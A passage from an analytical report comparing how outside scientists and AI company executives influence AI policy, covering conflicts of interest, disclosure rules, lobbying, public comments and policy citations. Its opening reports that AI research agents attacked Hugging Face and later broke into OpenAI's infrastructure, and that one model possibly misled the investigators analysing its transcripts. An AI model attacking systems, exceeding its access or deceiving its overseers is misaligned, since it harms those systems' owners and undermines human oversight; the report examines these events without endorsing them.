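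The investigators could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. This scope left out similar message boards in training since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of its safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. The investigation could not establish how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry into such causes could take weeks or months.

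OpenAI could then remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the work. It let the investigators quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

Readers have to take that largely on trust, since they can't see the transcripts. The investigators could not read most of them either. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. An OpenAI employee with the same number of transcripts would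 have faced much the same difficulty, so working inside the company only partly solves the problem.

### How well experts predict

If outsiders understood AI poorly, their forecasts about it should be inaccurate. The best recent record of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The panel includes people from the AI industry, so it measures the views of experts in general more than those of outsiders.

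The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict the best score by any AI system on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, nearly five years earlier than the median expert expected. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The problems on the test change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the 2026 forecast would still be wrong. In earlier work, the institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other tests.

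These mistakes are weak evidence about how lacking access to models affects experts' judgment, because the experts misjudged how fast public test scores would rise. Seeing unreleased models might have improved their forecasts, but so could extrapolating from past scores.

Longer-range forecasts are harder to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in 2026 gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that human-level AI existed. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The definition of human-level AI was demanding and even capped the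 AI's running cost, which pushes the date back. The company leaders, who have products to sell, may turn out to be closer, but they have not yet been proved right.

The wording of another question has drawn criticism. The panel described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually pick each description. The institute then presented the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that panelists weren't asked for probabilities. Someone who expects a quarter of panelists to choose "rapid" may not think rapid progress has a one-in-four chance.

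People who worry about catastrophe have both overestimated and underestimated how fast AI would advance. Bengio's 2023 warning, which looked two years ahead, was too early. Greenblatt knows the companies' work better than most outsiders, but according to Zvi he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic. One of the investigators of the July attack wrote a personal essay about it, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, in Planned Obsolescence. Policymakers should probably give more weight to outsiders' evidence about existing models than to the dates they predict, and treat executives' predicted dates with at least as much caution.

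### The price of being let in

Some outsiders would answer the original charge by saying that access costs too much independence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can decide much of what its assessors investigate and whom they talk to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer either.)

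The best evidence for this worry comes from the evaluators themselves. In a footnote to their report on the July attack, Wijk and colleagues admit they knew a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR does not take payment for such work, but it still depends on developers to invite it back.

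Even so, METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that the risk from automated research was low and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. An outsider without access could have suspected this, but Anthropic could have replied that they had not seen the data.

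The greater problem is that nobody else can check the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the assessment harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster and make the danger worse. That is a serious reason, but a company protecting its trade secrets would also give it. METR admitted that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

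Relying on METR's assessment of Anthropic is still better than relying on Anthropic's own. An even better arrangement would let several evaluators see the same evidence and disagree in public, and would not let the developer choose among them. The Illinois law only partly achieves this, because companies will commission their own auditors. Government inspectors would not need a developer's goodwill, but they answer to political leaders, and in June 2026 the White House told its own testing centre to stop publishing evaluations.

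## Who pays outside experts, and what they stand to gain

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so its funding has to come from elsewhere. Most people who advise governments on AI without working for a developer also need another source of income, and critics have accused nearly every kind of outside expert of serving whoever pays them. Critics tend to conflate whether an expert has a stake, whether she disclosed it, and whether it changed her advice. The first two are often easy to look up, but the third is much harder to detect.

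### Philanthropists in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. The three senators who ran the AI forums with Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

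The fellows cost little compared with Open Philanthropy's other grants:

| Recipient | Grants reported by Politico | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million (2022) | Places fellows in government |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million (2022) | Organised the extinction statement |
| RAND, a think tank | $15.5 million (2023) | Its staff testified on AI risk and proposed licences |
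| CSET at Georgetown | $97 million (2019 and 2021) | Its director testified on AI risk |
| OpenAI | $30 million (2017) | Trains frontier models |

The grants to the four organisations other than OpenAI total about $121 million, slightly less than Anthropic raised in a single funding round in 2021.

Some critics objected to the focus of this funding. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that talk of extinction would crowd out bias, misinformation and privacy. Raji also thought that licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy had close ties to both companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. RAND's chief executive had just joined a trust connected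 with Anthropic, although RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies most and so help smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon said that it did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, which does not fit well with Horizon's account of how it chose fellows. In the same document, Open Philanthropy wrote that it did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview.

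The financial part of the accusation looks weak. Moskovitz was worth nearly $19 billion and had promised to give the returns away, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licences, even though the company supposedly stood to gain from them. But Open Philanthropy plainly had a stake in the policy itself, because it wanted governments to take catastrophic risk seriously and paid for people who might help with that.

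Lazzaro (2023) summarised Politico's findings as influence wielded "covertly", which is somewhat unfair to Horizon because Politico found the fellows' placements, and the OpenAI job, on Horizon's own website. A better example of secrecy is an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND. He sent a detailed licensing proposal to several members of a policy network, said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not final, which is a normal reason to keep a draft private but a less convincing one once about 40 staffers have it.

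*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in 2025 David Sacks at the White House and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some safety groups were secretly serving themselves or billionaires. The groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. OpenAI had itself accepted money from Open Philanthropy, ten times what Horizon's first fellows cost.

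### Shares in a safety company

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had a more ordinary conflict of interest. Gray Swan, a company he co-founded, launched in July 2024 while the center's political arm was sponsoring SB 1047 in California. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024) pointed out that Gray Swan's tools seemed well suited to producing the audit data the bill would require.

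Within a week, Gray Swan (2024) replied that it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a sympathetic account, values the stake at about $20 million. Shares in such a young company are hard to price, but the stake was clearly worth a lot of money.

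Hendrycks's advice stayed the same after he no longer held the stake. The center's political arm campaigned for the bill until Newsom vetoed it, then promised to keep going. This is imperfect evidence that the stake didn't influence him, because he could hardly have dropped the bill that week without seeming to confirm the accusation. But he had organised the extinction statement more than a year before Gray Swan launched, so it seems unlikely that the shares explain his views.

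Hendrycks has also advised Musk's xAI on safety since 2023. Time's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that he takes a salary of $1 a year and says he holds no equity, and SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) gives the same terms. Those terms leave him almost no money to gain, but someone with a formal role at a developer is arguably no longer an outside expert.

### Bengio's nonprofit and its governments

Bengio's stake is much larger, but it belongs to an organisation, LawZero. It started in June 2025 with nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, was therefore helping to pay for the research of Bengio, the letter's most prominent scientific signatory.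 The Gates Foundation added a grant that August. LawZero (2025) put its total funding at more than US$35 million, though the size of the Gates grant was not disclosed, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

The money then began to come from organisations with more direct interests in AI policy. In July, LawZero accepted donated computing power from Nvidia (LawZero 2026). On 16 September it announced funding of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, several times what it had raised by the previous August. Sixteen days later, Carney appointed Bengio to the council that advises him on AI. Germany also helps to fund the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs.

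LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. By December 2026, LawZero thanked "government partners" on its home page and claimed insulation only from market pressures, which is more accurate. A scientist whose laboratory depends on Canadian government funding may find it harder to tell the prime minister that his AI strategy is a mistake.

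LawZero could also gain if governments become more worried about AI. It expects its system, Scientist AI, to provide guardrails for other companies' frontier models, so a law requiring such guardrails could create demand for it. Bengio would have no shares to sell, but his organisation would grow.

None of this can explain his early warnings, because he signed both public statements of 2023 two years before LawZero existed. He now runs something fairly similar to the AI defence laboratories he described to the Senate in July 2023. The simpler explanation is that he thought such work was necessary and started doing it himself when nobody else did, though a cynic could say he had lobbied for his own budget. His advice since September 2026 is harder to judge, because he now has a large public grant to protect.

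### Professors with companies

Some academics who want governments to wait for more evidence have commercial interests too. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had seventeen authors, and Casper and colleagues found that five had company ties the article did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, which makes her an insider. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together.ai), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl). Databricks had lobbied NTIA in favour of open models a few months before the article appeared.

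A note added to the article in October 2024 says that several of its seventeen authors had "unlisted affiliations" and that the article gave only their personal views. This is a poor disclosure. It doesn't name the six companies, which would have taken one more sentence, or say which authors had ties to them. A legislator can therefore tell that some of the authors have an interest, but not whose opinion to discount.

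It is unclear whether the ties shaped the article. The other twelve authors signed the same text, and Casper and colleagues report no undisclosed company ties for them. The five may still have pushed for a higher standard of evidence during drafting, and if so, earlier drafts would show it.

Casper and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some time worked for big technology companies or taken their money. Casper and colleagues compare these ties to the tobacco industry's funding of health research. However, the ties are so common that they predict little about a particular scientist's advice. Hinton worked for Google for years, and that did not make him an opponent of regulation.

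### What evaluators live on

Most of METR's funding comes from donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a fund housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. METR says it has never taken money from an AI company, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

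That last rule seems fairly new. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that the organisation was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. She admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It also competes with developers for staff at a time when pay is rising steeply. An evaluator who might want a job at Anthropic next year has a personal reason to stay on good terms with the company, regardless of METR's donation policy.

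The developers do give METR free use of their models, which is valuable. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for use. METR calls these free tokens "significant" but does not put a price on them, so readers cannot compare their value with METR's donations or judge how much losing them would hurt METR.

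METR can publish more freely than it once could. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR still limits what it says about itself. Under the policy in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its staff sort information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to tightly restricted, including information about its funding and relationships with developers.

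Apollo Research received $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy as a nonprofit project, but in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It set up a separate team to build products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. Alarming findings about agents would now help Apollo sell that software, while reassuring findings would please the developers it works with. Apollo published conflict-of-interest norms two months before the change and added new governance rules with it, but any company that tests a product and also sells a remedy for its problems will be suspected of bias.

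Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress, has nearly every kind of stake. Its *Our funding* page lists grants from Coefficient Giving that add up to about $48 million since 2022, nearly half of it in October 2026. Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, aims to charge at least what industry consultants do, and invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. It discloses all this on one page, which makes it easier to judge than the five professors, although its financial ties to the industry are probably wider than some of theirs.

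### Grants compared with equity

Executives usually have much more money at stake. A 1% stake in a company worth $100 billion is worth $1 billion, fifty times the estimate for Hendrycks's shares, and its value rises or falls with decisions about regulation. There are exceptions, such as Altman, who told the Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned enough to pay for his health insurance. But running the company gave him power and fame that a regulator could reduce.

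The kind of stake matters as well as its size, because it affects which way someone might lean. An executive with shares gains from rules that let his company keep growing, or that hurt its rivals more. A nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk gains when donors and ministers are frightened, and would struggle to raise money if it said the danger had passed. A professor with a start-up gains from light rules. METR has donors who worry about AI and developers who can withdraw its access. These pressures pull it in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

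Bengio also can't sell LawZero, which is funded by grants, the way he could sell equity in a company. But he can lose it, and the researchers he hired would then lose their jobs, which many people would find harder than losing shares.

### What advisers have to disclose

The rules on disclosure were mostly written for older conflicts, such as government contracts and drug trials.

| Adviser | What others can learn | What can stay hidden |
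|---|---|---|
| Witness in the US House | Related federal and foreign-government money; posts at organisations with an interest in the subject | Shares; grants from American companies and foundations |
| Witness in the US Senate | Whatever the witness or committee volunteers, as no equivalent rule covers the whole chamber | Potentially all of the above |
| American university researcher with federal grants | Significant financial interests, reported to the university | Often the same interests, from the policymaker she advises |
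| Writer of the international report | Name and affiliation | Grants and shares that an affiliation does not reveal |
| Member of the EU's scientific panel | A public declaration of interests | Details of an employer's contracts with developers |

The House's Truth in Testimony rule has strange results when applied to AI. If Bengio testified there about AI safety, he would have to disclose LawZero's money from Canada and Germany. A RAND researcher would not have to disclose RAND's $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy, because the foundation is neither federal nor foreign. The rule would have made little difference to the best-known testimony, since Altman, Marcus, Amodei, Bengio and Russell all testified in the Senate.

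University rules have a different weakness because they exist to protect research. A professor reports her start-up to an administrator, who decides whether it could bias a federally funded study. The rules don't require her to tell a governor about the company or mention it in an opinion article.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in government, including congressional fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Skaggs's request would be much easier to meet, because Congress has few staff who understand AI and Stretton's rule would take some of them off the subject they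 know best.

### Did the money change the advice?

Better disclosure would still not show whether a stake changed anyone's mind. Four kinds of evidence could help:

1. What the expert said before the money arrived.
2. What similar experts without the stake say.
3. Whether the expert ever advises something that would hurt the funder.
4. Drafts and correspondence from the time.

Hendrycks and Bengio do well on the first, and the twelve other authors help Li and her colleagues on the second. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is an example of the third.

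The Horizon fellows are the hardest case to judge, because the useful evidence is inside Senate offices. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan, and said only that the senator made his own decisions. The licences in the published plan would have covered GPT-4, which Altman had wanted to leave out. This suggests that if the former OpenAI employee in Blumenthal's office was there to protect OpenAI's interests, the effort failed on the point that mattered most to the company.

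Funders can also shape the advice legislators hear without changing anyone's opinion, by choosing which experts to pay. A commenter in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* relays a claim by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, that many funders avoided public pause campaigns because these could reduce their influence with AI companies. The claim is second-hand, and Elmore wanted the funding herself. If it is true, legislators heard less from people who wanted to stop the companies than they otherwise would have, even if every expert they met was sincere. Lists of rejected grant applications would help test the claim, but foundations rarely publish them.

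A disclosure rule that covered only payments would also miss the influence that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted to, because it came from the prospect of future access.

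## Outside scientists and company executives compared

Disclosure forms can show who pays an expert, but not whether ministers meet her as often as the head of an AI company. Some governments publish lists of their meetings, and researchers have tallied lobbying budgets, public comments and citations in official documents. These figures cover far more people than the eight cases do, though most measure reach rather than influence.

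### Meetings

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, held 15 meetings with seven large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, between January and March 2025, according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025). Stacey and Milmo (2025), in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*, counted 28 meetings between Kyle and the sector over six months, nearly 70% more often than his predecessor, Michelle Donelan. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* reports 161 meetings between the industry and ministers or senior civil servants in the second half of 2024. Kyle defended meeting companies as the way a government delivers value for the public.

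Kyle's meetings with Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft, Google and Amazon over three days in January 2025 were all about the government's new AI plan, according to the list his department published (DSIT, 2025).

These analyses give no comparable count for scientists, but universities appear in the lists of senior officials' meetings. In the autumn of 2025, for example, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, met Imperial College twice in about a week, according to DSIT (2026). Scientists may therefore see officials more often than ministers. Some meetings include both companies and outside experts. In May 2025, Kyle held a round table on AI and jobs with Google DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several others.

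The European figures at least put a limit on the scientists' share. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda?* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings held in 2025 by 13 commissioners involved in simplifying EU rules. Business groups had 84% of the meetings and civil society had 7.8%. That leaves about 8% for everyone else, so academics can't have had more than that unless Corporate Europe Observatory counted them as civil society. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* reports that companies and trade associations together had 69% of meetings with commissioners' personal staff, and nonprofits had 16%. Both counts cover every subject, so the balance on AI could differ.

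Counting meetings also gives each one equal weight. Weeks after Britain's 2024 election, the new government invited Google's AI chief to "sense check" its AI policy, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. That meeting could easily have mattered more than a dozen introductory meetings. The official lists rarely help readers tell such meetings apart. DSIT (2026) describes a meeting between Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and Microsoft only as an introduction to discuss the "UK Tech landscape".

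People with an official appointment may not need to ask for a meeting. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) reports in *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI* that four campaign groups have objected to the European Commission's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, also chairing the supervisory board of Siemens. Outside scientists can gain access the same way, as Bengio has through the EU's scientific panel.

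### Lobbying and the press

Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying in the United States from July to September 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures, from the companies' own filings, total $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog, the Project On Government Oversight, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods.

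Lobbying spending has risen sharply since 2023. Anthropic had only just registered to lobby in the third quarter of that year, when it spent at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Older companies still spend more than the newer developers. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with many other organisations. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, almost double the number in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025).

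Outside scientists have no comparable total. American lobbying law covers people who are paid to lobby, and it doesn't count testimony to a committee, so the week a professor might spend preparing for a Senate hearing isn't recorded. The figures also exclude what foundations spend on policy fellows.

Anthropic lobbies on export controls, which Amodei wants Congress to tighten. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore oversimplified when he said, according to Infobae, that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that filings list the subject of lobbying but not the side the company took, and that spending doesn't show that anyone changed a decision. Despite heavy spending, companies also failed to persuade Congress to ban state rules on AI,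 according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026).

Press coverage is harder still to compare, because there seems to be no published count of quotations that separates outside scientists from executives. Tran and colleagues write that industry has an enormous advantage in the media, but they give no figure of their own. A good count would record who set an article's subject as well as who is quoted in it. In 2023, for example, reporters covered a statement that scientists had organised, but put the executives in the headline.

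### What 2,664 public comments contained

Public comments are one of the few places where professors and companies answer the same question in the same format. For a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for AI-related proposals and requests for information. They kept 40 that had led to an official response, such as a guidance document or report, and collected 13,698 comments on them.

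Most of those comments were less than two pages long. The researchers discarded these 10,452, which came mostly from individuals, then removed duplicates and unreadable files. They converted the remaining 2,664 to plain text and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to find each sentence that cited something and match it with the source cited. To test the model, they marked the citations in 101 documents by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 means no missed or invented citations.

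This produced 26,540 citations. More than half were to websites, about a fifth to research articles, about a fifth to government documents, and the rest to laws and court cases.

Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model that controls for length. The model also accounts for some organisations commenting many times and some subjects attracting more citations. It predicts about 4 citations (e<sup>1.389</sup>) for a business comment of typical length and 2.4 times as many (e<sup>0.876</sup>), or nearly 10, for a university comment of the same length.

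| Commenter | Compared with a business | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil-society group | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

The gap is much wider for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. A second model, which handles each type of source separately, estimates that businesses cited roughly one research article for every four comments, while universities cited roughly two per comment.

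These numbers understate how well companies are represented. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so a company may leave those citations to its association. The study also counts only citations, so it misses what a company reports about its own tests or costs without citing anyone, which may be the information an agency lacks.

Universities also sometimes have a stake in the evidence they cite. Just 38 commenters, including nine universities and ten businesses, made more than half of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

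### What agencies do with comments

Universities presented much more evidence than companies did, but Tran and colleagues could not test whether this gave them more influence, because many of the 40 inquiries never led to a rule. Research on other subjects suggests several reasons why more evidence may not have more effect.

An agency has to consider comments, but it doesn't have to agree with them. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* traces how American courts turned the requirement to consider comments into a duty to respond to them. That duty gives lawyers a reason to write long submissions even if they don't expect to persuade anyone. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe how organised interests "pack the record" with material they can use in a later lawsuit. They also cite evidence that the same groups influence rules before the formal comment period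 opens, when a professor may not know that an agency is writing a rule.

Agencies also grant small requests more readily than large ones. *When Will They Listen?* examines economically important rules and finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. Mass comment campaigns often get nothing they ask for. In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, Prasad compared campaigns' requests with the changes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made to its rules and found that 54% of campaigns had no request that matched a change.

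The most detailed recent evidence also comes from the EPA. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, split its rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, and traced each one from the proposal to the final text. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But within a single rule the difference was too uncertain to count as an effect, and most of the revised obligations were ones that nobody had mentioned. There was no clear difference between the effects of opposition and support. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality lies mainly in who has the resources to find and contest the obligations that matter.

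The number of comments may also matter. Rossi and Stack (2023) write that industry submissions often dwarf the serious comments from nonprofits. In the AI study, businesses submitted the most comments of any group, at 709. Fan and Yao also cite an older study by Yackee and Yackee, in which only business commenters influenced final rules.

Good evidence still helps, though. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued data and technical recommendations. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied letters from members of Congress to the SEC, the financial regulator, and found that the agency responded more to better comments than to more powerful members. This is encouraging for professors, who have no formal power over the agency. But members of Congress already have an agency's attention, so the finding may not apply to people outside Congress.

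### Citations and preprints

Universities count how often official documents cite their research, usually with a database called Overton. Its software finds possible references in a document and looks them up in a registry of scholarly works. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, used Overton to check more than 18 million papers published between 2010 and 2019, and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them. The figure was 12.3% for the social sciences and humanities and 0.93% for mathematics and computer science.

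AI researchers shouldn't read too much into that low number, because citations take years to build up. Policy documents had cited 6.5% of the papers from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019. A paper about a 2026 model may be out of date before most officials read it.

Overton also has biases. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17.5 million documents in the database. Of these, 67% were in English and 40% came from the United States. Only 4.7% of government documents cited any research, compared with 31% of those from think tanks. Because Overton counts both as policy documents, a professor can improve her score through think tank citations even if no official reads her papers. Overton also tends to miss sources without a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals assign. System cards and blog posts usually lack one,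 so the database probably undercounts what developers contribute. It also sorts papers by field, which doesn't separate those by professors from those by Google employees.

Preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, have made it easier for both groups to be cited quickly. They made up 42% of the research citations in the AI comments, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) reports that the share of American academic papers about AI and policy citing at least one preprint rose from 2.8% in 2015 to 50.4% in 2023, then fell to 37.8% in 2024.

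There is less evidence about governments' own documents. Tran and colleagues cite a later study by Suh and Byrne as showing that preprint citations in AI "policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. Suh's earlier study explicitly excluded government publications, so it would be worth checking what the later one counts before relying on this figure. If the figure is right, officials increasingly use research that no journal has checked. This helps outside scientists keep up with new models, but it helps companies just as much, because they can publish favourable results about their own products equally fast.

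### The eight cases scored

These counts don't show what happened to any particular proposal, so the table below scores each case at the four levels of influence. "Executives" includes company lobbyists and trade associations. "Strong" means the public record connects the group to the result more clearly than it supports any other explanation. "Some" means a partial or disputed connection, and "none" means no visible sign of one. For access, the scores describe how well each group could reach policymakers.

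| Case | Group | Access | Agenda | Text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, 2023 | Outsiders | Some: Biden met scientists, perhaps for other reasons | Strong: two leaders quoted their statement | Cannot tell: EU legislators promised new rules, but ChatGPT had alarmed them too | None: no pause |
| | Executives | Strong: the White House hosted company chiefs | Strong: Sunak cited developers' own warnings | None: neither leader took up Altman's proposed agency | Cannot tell: governments may never have wanted a pause |
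| Congress, 2023–2024 | Outsiders | Strong: nine of 21 Senate witnesses | Some: Marcus prompted Altman's warning | Some: the licences would have covered GPT-4 | Cannot tell: Biden's order matched requests from both groups |
| | Executives | Strong: about half the guests at Schumer's first forum | Some: Altman proposed licences at the first hearing | Some: "safety brakes" was Microsoft's term | Some: Biden's order built on their commitments |
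| International reports | Outsiders | Strong: governments commissioned them | Some: summits discussed the same risks | Strong: scientists controlled the wording | Some: a list of dangers reached Californian law |
| | Executives | Some: company staff held four of 40 UN seats | Cannot tell: members debated in private | Cannot tell: same reason | None: no known rule |
| California | Outsiders | Strong: Newsom commissioned their report | Strong: Wiener amended SB 53 to fit it | Strong: legislators copied its sentences | Some: incident reports became law, audits did not |
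| | Executives | Strong: Anthropic negotiated over SB 1047 | Cannot tell: Li and the companies shared objections | Strong: Anthropic got a new regulator removed | Strong: the audit disappeared after trade groups objected |
| EU code | Outsiders | Strong: they chaired the drafting | Some: loss of control stayed compulsory | Strong: they wrote every draft | Some: the Commission now treats outside testing as a duty |
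| | Executives | Strong: they had their own workshops | Cannot tell: the AI Act had set most topics | Some: copyright duties became weaker | Some: Meta could refuse to sign but not escape the Act |
| Open models | Outsiders | Some: they sent comments, as anyone could | Strong: NTIA adopted their test | Strong: NTIA copied two passages | Cannot tell: NTIA already favoured openness |
| | Executives | Some: they also sent comments | Cannot tell: they used the academics' term | Some: NTIA quoted several companies | Cannot tell: same reason |
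| Washington after January 2025 | Outsiders | Some: Congress invited them, the White House rarely did | Cannot tell: some witnesses wanted what the White House already wanted | None: no visible sign | None: no law on frontier models |
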